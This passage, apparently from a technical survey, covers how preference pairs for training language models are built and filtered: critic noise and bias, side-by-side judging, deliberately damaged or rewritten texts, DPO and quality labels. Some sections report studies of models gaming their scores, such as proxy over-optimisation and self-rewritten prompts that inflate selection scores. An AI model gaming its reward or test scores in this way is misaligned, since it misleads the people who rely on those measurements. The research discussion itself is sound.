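| 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.8 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 1.6 | 99% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 2.4 | Over 99.9% |

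A minimum margin therefore makes pairs more reliable but leaves fewer. With t = e = 1, about 32% of random pairs have a margin of at least 2, and 13% have a margin of at least 3.

Having many candidates widens the measured margin even when all the answers are equally good. With 32 such answers and e equal to 1, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 4 points on average. If those two answers were scored again independently, the difference between them would average zero. This is an extreme case of regression to the mean, the tendency of items picked for extreme noisy scores to be less extreme when measured again.

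A margin is therefore more trustworthy when the candidates really differ more. Xu and colleagues used models of very unequal ability, which makes t large, so most of their 3.77-point margin is probably real. Thirty-two answers from one model are more alike, so more of the same measured margin would be due to chance.

POP shows how large the shrinkage can be. Huang and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write its own rubrics and score the same health answers again. On a scale from 0 to 2, the chosen and rejected answers were 1.28 points apart in the small model's scores but only about 0.4 apart in GPT-4o-mini's. Random errors in GPT-4o-mini's scores would roughly cancel out over so many pairs, so if its scores are otherwise right, r is about 0.3.

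Even so, GPT-4o-mini ranked the chosen answer at least as high as the rejected one in 85% of pairs. The two models' rankings of all the answers to a question had a correlation of only 0.34. The small model was therefore poor at ranking the full set but fairly good at picking a better and a worse answer to pair.

Huang and colleagues also tried questions from a health benchmark with rubrics written by experts, and agreement on the order of the pairs was 79%. A language model still did the grading. The small model had no article to consult in this test, which may explain some of the drop.

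### Measuring the noise

*The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates something close to r by scoring the same answers 50 times. Differences between answers accounted for 58% of the variance in one judge's scores and 77% in the other's. The rest came from the judge giving the same answer different scores. If these shares were the right values of r, a measured margin of 2 would mean an average true difference of about 1.2 for the first judge and 1.5 for the second.

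However, repeated scoring can miss a lot of error, because if a judge misreads an answer the same way all 50 times, the mistake counts as real quality. Most small critics give the same text the same score every time, so this method would put their r at 1 no matter how often they were wrong. Taking the median of three runs, as Yu and colleagues did, likewise removes only the errors that change between runs. Estimating a critic's r requires a separate set of ratings, preferably from people.

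### Bias does not shrink

The formula for r assumes that errors are independent, but many critics have a consistent taste for some feature, such as length. The margin then has three parts:

m = (q₁ − q₂) + b(f₁ − f₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Suppose the critic has a length bias that adds half a point for every 100 words. If two answers are equally good but one is 200 words longer, the longer one scores one point higher, apart from random error. Scoring them again doesn't remove this gap, and neither does using a second critic with the same bias.

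Random errors in the critic's scores partly cancel out during training because they favour the longer text in some pairs and the shorter text in others, but a bias towards length favours the longer text every time. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest can increase the effect of this bias, because an answer is more likely to come first if it is both good and long.

POP's 100-word limit would cap this critic's length bias at half a point per pair. But the chosen answer could still be slightly longer in nearly every pair, so it makes sense to also check that the average difference in length is close to zero. The limit doesn't control for style or authorship. Taking all the candidates from one model, as Huang and Yu both did, at least prevents the pairs from contrasting one model's habits with another's.

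A shared taste, for example for confident and tidy answers, could also explain some of GPT-4o-mini's agreement with POP's small model.

### Scoring separately or side by side

Most of the scores so far come from pointwise rating. Kumar and colleagues compared it with rating two texts side by side and found a large difference between the methods. They needed to know how far each candidate reply was from the human adviser's. For the pointwise method, a judge rated the two replies separately and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other. For the side-by-side method, the judge saw both replies and estimated the difference directly, once in each order, and the researchers averaged the two estimates.

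Two judges, Gemma and Qwen, rated six candidate replies for each of 300 situations, both side by side and separately. The test built pairs from one judge's ratings and checked whether the other judge agreed on which reply was better. When the replies were rated side by side, the other judge agreed 87% or 90% of the time, depending on whose ratings built the pairs. When they were rated separately, it agreed only 53% or 47% of the time.

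The low figures are surprising, because the two judges had agreed on 75% of separately rated pairs before the researchers applied their selection rule, and a minimum margin should make pairs more reliable. Ties may partly explain this, since the 75% appears to exclude pairs that either judge rated as a tie, and ratings on such coarse scales often tie. The correlation between the two judges' preferences, which is easier to interpret, was 0.71 for side-by-side ratings and 0.36 for separate ones. The researchers estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven separate ratings per reply, but fewer than two side-by-side ratings.

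Side-by-side ratings also matched the majority of human rankings more often, 73% of the time compared with 63% to 69% for separate ratings.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its two judges compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, judging each pair 50 times with the order shuffled. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. Each judge was perfectly consistent on at least eight questions, but on another eight, over 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. A single verdict matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95%.

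Both findings can hold because they come from very different pairs. The answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* were nearly equal by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was often no real difference to find. A forced verdict also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Kumar and colleagues asked for the size of the difference, averaged both orders and discarded small differences. Reading two texts together can help a judge notice a real difference, but it can't make the verdict reliable when the texts are nearly equal.

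The benefit also depends on what the judge is rating. Kumar and colleagues measured distance from a particular human reply, which is hard to do without looking at that reply. They found that separate ratings were already fairly reliable for the general quality of advice.

Huang and colleagues tested side-by-side rating in POP by comparing every answer with one of medium length. This raised the overall ranking's correlation with GPT-4o-mini's from 0.34 to 0.44. But it barely affected the best-against-worst pairs, which were in the right order 84% of the time, compared with 85% for separate scores. Side-by-side rating therefore seems most useful when the two texts are close, as in the near misses that Kumar's rule selects.

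A developer could combine the two methods by scoring every candidate separately, then comparing only the shortlisted pairs side by side. Comparing each pair in both orders would be enough to find and drop the pairs whose winner depends on the order. This wouldn't remove bias, and the results in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* suggest it could add some.

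## Building pairs by rewriting or damaging a text

A developer can build a pair by making a better or worse version of one text instead of searching for two comparable texts. If the edit changes only the property of interest, the two versions share their subject, length and style, so a model trained on the pair can learn little besides that property.

Here is an invented text for ten-year-olds with three edits, scored for accuracy by the same rubric as the volcano pages:

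| Version | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Magma is melted rock under the ground. It rises because it is lighter than the solid rock around it. At the surface we call it lava, and it always flows slowly. | 3 |
| Improved | Magma is melted rock under the ground. It rises because it is lighter than the solid rock around it. At the surface we call it lava, and it usually flows slowly. | 5 |
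| Damaged | Magma is melted rock under the ground. It rises because it is heavier than the solid rock around it. At the surface we call it lava, and it always flows slowly. | 1 |
| Bad edit | Volcanoes are nature's most amazing fireworks! Deep beneath your feet, melted rock called magma is bubbling away. It's lighter than the solid rock around it, so up it goes! At the surface we call it lava, and it usually flows so slowly that you could walk away from it. | 5 |

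The original contains a small error, because some lava flows fast. The improved version changes one word to correct it, and the damaged version changes another word, which makes the main explanation wrong. The bad edit also corrects the error, but it is 18 words longer and much more excitable in tone. A model trained to prefer it to the original might learn to use exclamation marks without learning anything about accuracy.

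With edits this small, the label has to come from the edit itself, because a fastText critic would give the first three versions almost the same score and a minimum margin would discard these pairs. The developer already knows that the damaged version is worse. But a flawed edit makes the label unreliable, and language models often change more than they should.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had GPT-4-turbo make minimal improvements to answers from a smaller model, Llama-3-8B. Of the distinct tokens in an original and its revision, 43% appeared in both. That overlap was much higher than the 24% between a Llama answer and a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer, but only slightly higher than the 39% between two separate Llama answers. One revision corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three but also adds a remark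 about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

### Opposite instructions to one model

An early method has one model write both texts. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a model the same conversation twice, asking once for a harmless reply and once for a harmful one. They kept the two prompts as alike as possible so that the replies would differ mainly in harmfulness. The harmless reply became the chosen text without any scoring.

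The usual method at the time was to sample two replies to the same prompt and have a model pick the better one. Yang and colleagues trained one preference model on pairs made this way and another on pairs made with opposite instructions, then tested both on 2,000 pairs that people had judged. When a 7-billion-parameter model made the pairs, the preference model for opposite instructions agreed with people on harmlessness 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 36% for the usual method. On helpfulness, the figures were 64% and 61%.

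The team also tried having the model judge the finished pairs and relabel them. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this gave much worse results. For harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on the original automatic labels 86% of the time. With a 30-billion-parameter model, that figure fell to 55%, and the relabelled pairs did better for story outlines. The smaller model apparently couldn't reliably recognise the contrasts it had written. Current models are much stronger, so rescoring is now a sensible check. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) already included this step, because a model may misunderstand its instructions or write a better reply by chance when asked for a worse one.

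A model given opposite instructions writes two new texts, so the developer has little control over their length. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the chosen reply has 36 words and the rejected one has 19.

### Inserting a known error

Damaging a good text in a specific way gives more control. Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRegQA-EU*, did this with answers to questions about European financial law. They used four main kinds of damage:

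- A law swap keeps the article number but cites the wrong law.
- An article swap cites the right law but the wrong article.
- An invented citation refers to a law that doesn't exist.
- Invented text adds a false rule without a citation, such as an exemption for branches with fewer than 50 employees.

The team began with 2,134 questions that European regulators had officially answered. Two large models answered each question, and three judge models scored the answers. The team kept a pair only if all three judges scored the same answer higher, at least one of them by 1.5 points or more. The team then applied the damage to the remaining 359 pairs.

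The paper describes this last step inconsistently. One part describes damaging the preferred answer, another describes damaging the less-preferred one, and a worked example shows damage to the regulator's own answer. Damaging a copy of the preferred answer would create a pair that differs only in the damage. If the less-preferred answer were damaged instead, the wrong citation would be added to a text that already scored about two points lower on accuracy, so the pair would also differ in many other ways.

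Rakhmasari and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on the pairs and compared its citations with those in the official answers to 100 new questions. Preference tuning on all the pairs lowered the citations' F1 from 0.245 to 0.229. Training on one kind of damage at a time gave 0.251 for law swaps and between 0.225 and 0.231 for the others. Law swaps may have worked best because spotting them requires some knowledge of the law, whereas at least one invented citation, to a regulation dated 2039, can be spotted without it. But a gain of 0.006 on 100 questions could easily be chance, so the experiment provides no real evidence that damaged citations taught the model to cite better.

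These results give a reason to check citations by rule where possible. Training on the chosen answers alone raised the judges' average score the most, from 1.96 to 2.28, but lowered the F1 to 0.181. The answers became longer and contained about five citations each, most of them unsupported. Two of the judges agreed on citation quality only slightly more than expected by chance.

### Asking for a worse text that looks fine

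A developer can also let a model choose the flaw. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to improve a bank of about a thousand criteria for judging answers, starting with pairs whose better answer was already known. When the current criteria ranked a pair wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin, a large model received the better answer and wrote an alternative. The model was told to make the alternative look plausible to a casual reader but worse on at least one substantive point, without signalling the flaw.

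The team kept whichever answer, among the new one and the existing rejected ones, fell short of the better answer by the smallest margin. A model then proposed new criteria to separate the two. With the finished criteria, a judge picked the better answer in 82.8% of 1,147 difficult pairs. When the team left out the plausible but inferior answers, accuracy fell to 79.0%, or about 44 fewer correct pairs.

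Sun and colleagues instruct a model to produce worse answers and assume that the new answers are worse. The model could easily fail to include a real flaw, and choosing the answer with the narrowest margin makes it more likely that an answer without one is selected. The contrastive pair would then have a good text as its rejected example. A developer could reduce this risk by having the model describe the flaw separately, so that a person or another model can confirm it.

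### Improving weak web text

All these methods of damage need a good text to start from, and much of the web is not good. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead improves text, using a method called REWIRE. Llama-3.3-70B reasoned about the purpose of each web page in a set that had passed only basic filters, then wrote an improved version. A fastText classifier kept the top 10% of the rewrites.

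The team mixed these rewrites with the top 10% of the original pages. Models trained on the mixture scored higher on average across 22 tests than models trained on the selected originals alone. The gain was 1.0 percentage points for models with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 for 3 billion and 2.5 for 7 billion. The gain at 3 billion depended on using 60% original text; an equal mixture gained only 0.2 points. Models trained on rewrites alone did worse than those trained on originals alone at both sizes tested.

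About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages whose original version had missed the top 10%. Each of these pages could serve as the rejected text in a contrastive pair, with its rewrite as the chosen one, but the two may differ in content because Nguyen and colleagues let the model fill gaps and add knowledge. They compared the embeddings of 1,000 rewrites with those of the originals to check how well the meaning was kept. The rewrites were usually similar to the originals, though less so than Wikipedia-style paraphrases. Where similarity was low, the original was often very short or a jumble such as a product listing, and the model had to supply more of the content. Pairing a product listing with an essay would teach a model little about improving a text. The added material may also be false, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest further filters to verify it.

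The team scored originals and rewrites with two different classifiers, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't give a meaningful margin either.

### Checking an edited pair

An edited pair should pass five checks before anyone trains on it:

- The meaning is the same apart from the intended change. Comparing embeddings can catch a rewrite that has drifted off its subject, but it could easily miss a change from "lighter" to "heavier". Factual texts need a comparison of their individual claims.
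- Only the target dimension has moved. In the volcano example, accuracy should change while clarity, completeness and focus stay the same.
- The two versions have similar lengths, and neither the chosen nor the rejected texts are longer on average across the whole set.
- A different judge, which neither wrote nor selected the edit, still prefers the chosen version in both orders.
- Nothing in the wording gives away which version is the edited one.

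A language model leaves characteristic phrasing in the texts it edits. If the edited version is always the chosen one, preference tuning can teach that phrasing instead of the rubric. A developer can test for this by training a simple classifier to tell edited texts from originals. If the classifier succeeds, one remedy is to have the same model write both the improved and the damaged version. Another is to use equal numbers of improved and damaged texts, each paired with its original, so that the edited version is the chosen one in only half the pairs.

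*RePair* (2026), which builds pairs for search models, has its editor make several candidates for each edit and then selects one. A developer who does the same can use another candidate if one fails a check.

Control edits can show whether a critic responds to the content of an edit or to editing in general. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) examines models that reject an option because its description lacks some attribute. It repeats the question with an added sentence that supplies the attribute, with a control sentence of similar length, and with no edit. A similar test for a data critic could use two copies of a page, adding a sentence about why magma rises to the first and an equally long sentence about hotel prices to the second. If both sentences raised the completeness score by the same amount, the critic would be responding to length.

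### Keeping only the rewrites that score higher

Choosing the highest-scoring of several rewrites inflates the apparent gain, just as selecting a pair inflates its margin. If developers skip these checks and keep a model's highest-scoring rewrite whenever the critic scores it above the original, every rewrite they keep will look like an improvement, even if none is. For example, if four rewrites are exactly as good as the original and the critic's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring rewrite will score about 0.5 points above the original on average.

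Harmful rewrites can also be accepted because of scoring error. Suppose a rewrite makes a text 0.5 points worse, and the error in the measured score change has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The measured score will still rise 16% of the time, and in those cases the average rise will be about 0.26 points.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in models that rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and a program tested them on a small set of questions that stayed the same across rounds. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that were not used in the selection.

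The final score on the selection questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. On the banking task with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy stayed about the same. Most rewrites after the first were harmful.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve the final results. One rule chose a rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half. Another required a statistically significant improvement, and it lost most of the possible gain on the question-classification task. A small audit did make the reported gains more accurate. When Hu and Tang tested the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh questions, the average overstatement disappeared and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still about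 as large as a typical gain.

The study tested instructions rather than documents, so its 13 to 20 points can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on a critic's scale. But a score used to choose a rewrite will still usually overstate how much the rewrite helped. Using more data to select is harder to apply to a critic. An instruction's score is an average over many questions, so a longer test reduces the noise, whereas a critic gives each document a single score and its biases don't average out. Rewriting more documents would therefore only give a more precise measurement of the inflated gain. To measure the real gain, the developer needs ratings that weren't used to choose the rewrites, from people or at least from a different judge.

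### Refreshing the critic with new ratings

Repeated rewriting can produce texts unlike anything in the critic's training data. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied a similar problem in models learning to write short stories and research plans. A weaker model, the proxy, scored each text during training, and a stronger model stood in for a human expert. Training for higher proxy scores also raised the stronger model's scores at first, but within a few hundred steps the stronger model's scores began to fall, a problem known as over-optimisation.

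At that point, Ye and Benton stop, collect new expert assessments of the latest texts, update the proxy and continue. Updating the proxy by rewriting its prompt achieved only about a third of the improvement possible with expert scores throughout. Regularly fine-tuning it on the expert's written assessments worked much better. For stories, this achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with as few as a twentieth as many expert assessments, and all of it with a third as many. For research plans, it achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many.

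A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much less robust. Each update realigned it with the expert, but over-optimisation returned within 200 steps. This is a risk when a data critic guides rewriting, since most critics learn only from numerical scores. Written justifications may be worth generating for this purpose, even if they are too expensive to produce for a whole corpus.

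Collecting enough assessments may be harder when the experts are people. Even the lightest fine-tuning schedule began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. A developer with fewer ratings could at least have people rate a sample of the kept rewrites after each round and stop when those ratings no longer improve.

### Training the next critic on its mistakes

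The texts that fool a critic can help to train its replacement. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, did something similar with a judge that picks the better of two answers with the help of a short rubric. A model writes a new rubric for each pair, and some of these rubrics lead the judge to the wrong answer. To find good and bad examples, Kawabata and Sugawara took pairs whose better answer they already knew and computed the judge's margin in its favour:

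m = log p(better answer) − log p(worse answer)

Here p is the probability that the judge gives to each choice, so the margin is positive when the judge picks correctly. The researchers measured the margin without a rubric and then with each of 16 rubrics. A rubric counted as helpful if it raised the margin and the judge picked correctly, and as misleading if it lowered the margin and the judge picked wrongly. For example, if the margin without a rubric was 0.5, a rubric that raised it to 0.8 was helpful and one that lowered it to −0.3 was misleading. A rubric that lowered it to 0.2 was neither, because the judge still picked the better answer.

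The rubric writer was trained with the most helpful rubric for each pair as the chosen text and the most misleading one as the rejected text. The judge also learned to identify misleading rubrics and decide without them. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full system averaged 83.5% on three benchmarks. Leaving the misleading rubrics out of training lowered this to 80.7%, the largest drop from removing any component. In a separate test with nine poor rubrics out of every ten, the trained judge was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a judge that had not learned to identify misleading rubrics. A weaker base model improved less and seemed to reject some useful rubrics.

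C2 contrasts rubrics, but a developer could train a data critic on contrasting documents in a similar way. If the critic scores the damaged volcano text as highly as the original, that pair is a good training example for the next version. The developer should keep at least one kind of damage out of the training set and test the new critic on it, because a critic trained on invented citations might learn to spot regulations from 2039 and still miss a real law cited in the wrong place.

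## What models learn from good and bad examples

A developer can use a critic's scores for preference tuning on contrastive pairs, or can instead keep every document and put a label or critique in front of it, as Korbak and colleagues did with "good" and "bad" markers.

### What preference tuning raises and lowers

The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For each pair, training minimises this loss:

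L = −log σ(β × [log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))])

Here c is the chosen text and r is the rejected one. The model in training gives c the probability p(c), given the prompt that both texts share. The reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training, gives c the probability p₀(c). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller change in the probabilities is then enough to lower the loss.

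This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with β × log(p/p₀) as each text's score. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows where that score comes from. Suppose some reward R(y) measures how good a text y is. The model that best balances high reward against staying close to the reference is:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)/Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both texts, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A developer can therefore train on the pairs without first building a reward model.

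DPO only requires the chosen text to become more likely relative to the rejected text, so the probability of both can fall. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the chosen text's probability and halving the rejected text's lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the chosen text's probability and dividing the rejected text's by eight gives the same loss.

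*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the probability a chosen text loses during training can go to texts that mean the opposite, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts can make it less safe. This tends to happen when the model represents the chosen and rejected texts similarly, and removing the pairs with the most similar texts prevented it. Pairs made by controlled edits carry this risk because their texts are so alike. In the damaged volcano text, everything before "lighter" or "heavier" is the same in both versions and cancels out of the loss, so the model learns only from that word and what follows it. The developer should check during training that the chosen texts aren't becoming less likely.

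The critic's margin doesn't appear in the formula either, so a training pair with a margin of 0.5 counts as much as one with a margin of 3.

### Weak texts that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, asked whether a model can learn from pairs in which both texts are worse than its own. They took a public set of answer pairs and removed answers from any model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better. Training Llama-3.2-3B to imitate the preferred answer in each remaining pair lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while training it with DPO on the same pairs raised the average from 57.8 to 59.0.

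The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had not yet been preference-tuned. For each of about 265,000 prompts, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion each wrote an answer. The larger model's answer was always labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", even if the larger model's was worse. GPT-4o later judged the pairs and agreed with these labels 80.5% of the time.

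DPO on these pairs raised the model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data gave 63.0, but that data required much larger models to write the answers and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings. Even pairing answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which itself scored 45.8, with answers from a model a third its size raised the average to 59.3.

The researchers then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The results improved as the average gap between the two models widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. By this measure, the mean margin of 3.77 in the Apertus 1.5 pairs is far wider than necessary. But 0.55 can't serve as a minimum margin for single pairs, because it is a gap between averages and such data contains many pairs in the wrong order.

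Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. They paired texts from the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) with texts from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Both the chosen and the rejected texts became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both texts are much better than the model's own, because the model learns to avoid good answers.

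They also proved that learning from weak pairs can work in a much simpler setting, with classifiers that answer yes or no. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the ideal direction. Let a₀ be the cosine similarity between the classifier in training and the ideal, where 1 means a perfect match. Let a_c and a_r be the same measure for the classifiers that supply the chosen and rejected answers. Training moves the first classifier towards the better source and away from the worse one, and this helps if:

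(a_c − a_r)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × n

Here n measures how much the same movement adds to errors the classifier already makes. The formula depends on the difference between the sources, so both sources can be worse than the classifier they train. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time and the sources are right 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of sources will improve it. This result assumes the sources' errors are random, which keeps n small. Language models trained on similar web text probably share many errors, so the result may not fully apply to them.

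Later experiments found limits. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared pairs written by two fixed models with data from a larger pool of models. Training on the two-model pairs was less stable and gave significantly lower scores across several models. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training a stronger model to prefer the answers of a 7-billion-parameter search model over those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered the stronger model's F1 by 1.3 points on a question-answering benchmark. In most of the pairs, both answers were wrong, so comparing them with the correct answers couldn't show which was better. Model size is evidently an easy but unreliable substitute for a critic's scores.

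### Five thousand pairs or sixteen thousand

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied which differences matter when a model learns to reason. They trained Nemotron-8B, an open reasoning model, on 16,500 pairs of worked solutions to mathematical problems. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen solutions and one with 3 billion wrote the rejected ones. A judge with 120 billion parameters rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five properties:

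- use of the facts given in the problem
- choice of strategy
- step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before
- accuracy of the calculations
- lack of padding.

For each property, the team trained on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rated difference. Training on these subsets worked as well as training on the full set, and sometimes better. On hard mathematical problems, the full set gave 60% accuracy and every subset came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently, but its effect is hard to separate from that of strategy because the 1,000 pairs with the largest differences in each overlapped by 87%.

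Lee and colleagues conclude that wide differences make the data more efficient. But they report no comparison with 5,000 random pairs, and the full set may simply contain more pairs than the model needs. Their curves also fit that explanation, since 1,000 selected pairs already raised mathematics scores by about two points.

A second experiment tested whether the signal comes from correct answers. The team took 3,500 problems and had one model write all the solutions, then built four sets of pairs:

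- a correct solution preferred to an incorrect one
- a correct solution preferred to another correct one
- an incorrect solution preferred to another incorrect one
- an incorrect solution preferred to a correct one.

Nemotron-8B scored 71.1% on mathematics before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after it, depending on the set of training pairs. Pairs that favoured a correct solution over an incorrect one raised the score most, and pairs of two incorrect solutions raised it least. Even reversed pairs, which favoured the incorrect solution, raised the score.

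The correctness of the final answer therefore explains at most a small part of the improvement. Lee and colleagues infer that the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning, but this experiment didn't measure that quality. They also don't describe a rule for choosing between two correct solutions by the same model. If the choice was arbitrary, those pairs had no consistent difference in quality, yet they helped too. In that case, some of the gain may be unrelated to which solution was chosen. For example, the team kept the best-performing checkpoint from each training run, which could by itself raise a score slightly above an untrained model's.

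When the same weak model wrote the rejected solutions, using stronger models to write the chosen ones steadily improved results in science and programming but hardly changed them in mathematics. The average difference in step coherence between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points, and the differences in the other four properties also grew. Because all five grew together, this result can't show which property the trained model learned from.

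### A label in front of every document

Unlike preference tuning, which needs two comparable texts, labeling works on any document. In *Introspective X Training*, a judge model from the Qwen family rates each document on five dimensions and gives it an overall score from 1 to 5. The overall score determines which of five labels, from "low" to "high", goes at the start of the document. Training then proceeds as usual on the label and document together. When using the trained model, people put the label they want before the prompt, as with Korbak's markers.

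The team trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 106 billion tokens and labelled only two collections, one of mathematics and one of code. The model averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for a model trained on the same text without labels. Most of the gain came from mathematics and code. Accuracy rose from 35.8% to 50.2% on a test of grade-school mathematics but fell from 58.1% to 56.1% on the ARC science questions.

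In other runs, which continued the training of an existing model, labelled data reached the same accuracy with up to 2.8 times less computing. The comparison counts the cost of labelling:

total operations = 6 × N × T + 2 × M × U

The model has N parameters and trains on T tokens. The judge has M parameters and reads and writes U tokens in total. Training takes three times as much compute per parameter and token as rating does.

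The judge has 30 billion parameters, far more than the critics in the earlier examples, and about 3 billion of them are active per token. In the run from scratch, labelling the two collections would add about 2% to the training compute if M counts only active parameters, or 21% if it counts all of them. Labelling the entire corpus would add 13% by the first count or 133% by the second. Using a critic with half a billion parameters to label the entire corpus would add about 2%. The experiment doesn't show whether labels from such a small critic, which would contain more errors, would help as much.

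For a fixed corpus of mathematical text, keeping and labelling the weaker documents also worked better than removing them. Each model trained on labelled documents from the top one, two or three of five quality levels. Models that saw three levels did best, and their advantage grew with more training. The model restricted to the top level eventually got worse, presumably because it had seen the same few documents too often.

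The gains were smaller in supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns from example conversations. On three datasets, the averages rose by 1.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. Developers have usually already filtered such data heavily, so most documents get similar scores. On the third dataset, pairwise rating with seven comparisons per example and Bradley–Terry scores added another 0.7 points.

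### When "low" works as well as "high"

If the model had learned the rubric's idea of quality, better labels should lead to better answers. To test this, the team took a model that had continued training on the same mixture and tried each label in turn:

| Label before the prompt | Grade-school mathematics | Harder mathematics | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 |
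| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 |
| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 |

In grade-school mathematics, the results follow the order of the labels. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, every label gives a gain of at least seven points, and "low" does slightly better than "high". Only the mathematics and code collections had labels during training, so the model could have learned to associate any label with those two subjects. This would explain the MBPP results even if the model learned nothing about quality.

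Results on code were also weak in a separate experiment, in which the model continued training on code alone. It solved 44.8% of the HumanEval tasks with the label "medium-low" but only 36.0% with "high", about the same as a model trained without labels. On MBPP, programs written under "high" were about 60% longer and failed more often because they required libraries that weren't installed. The general-purpose rubric favored tidy boilerplate and had given the top score to only about 3.5% of the code, much of it narrow in style.

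The MBPP scores were also misleading at first. The benchmark rejected any function with an unexpected name, and the label "high" led the model to use longer, more descriptive names. The model's score under that label rose from 21.8% to 59.4% after the team added the expected name to the prompt.

This experiment gives no reason to prefer written critiques to labels. Replacing labels with critiques raised the average on the eight benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.7, but the team tried 50 different critiques in front of the test questions and kept the one that worked best. The same search raised the score of a model trained without any critiques from 46.8 to 49.6. Critiques therefore added 6.1 points over a baseline with the search, while labels added 6.3 over a baseline without it.

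### Ranking a model's own attempts

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) brought contrastive pairs into pretraining. Its method, self-improving pretraining, splits a document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. The model in training writes up to 16 continuations of the opening. The candidates can also include the original continuation and a rewrite by a stronger model. A judge scores the candidates, and DPO uses the best as the chosen text and the worst as the rejected text.

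Tan and colleagues trained one judge from Llama-3.1-8B. They had a 70-billion-parameter model spoil the original continuations so that the better text in each pair was known, which gave about 75,000 training examples for quality. For safety, they used about 3,200 texts that the larger model had classified the same way in all eight attempts. Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge when its reasoning led to the right verdict, and its scores rose from near chance to over 90%. The tests used spoiled texts and clear-cut safety cases, which are easier to judge than most real comparisons. The team also tried OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as a judge without further training.

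For quality, the judge compares every candidate with every other. Seventeen candidates make 136 pairs, and a candidate's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In safety runs, the judge also rates each candidate's safety separately, and the ranking combines both results. In factuality runs, the judge also checks each candidate for false statements, using the original continuation as the reference. A candidate gets an extra 1 point if it has none, 0.5 if it may have some and 0 if it definitely does.

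Early in training, the original text and the rewrite win more often because the model's own attempts are poor, but this shifts towards the model's attempts as it improves. The rewrite wasn't essential, and adding it to the original and 16 attempts lowered the safety score from 91.1 to 88.9.

The main experiments continued the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model, with a separate run for each aim:

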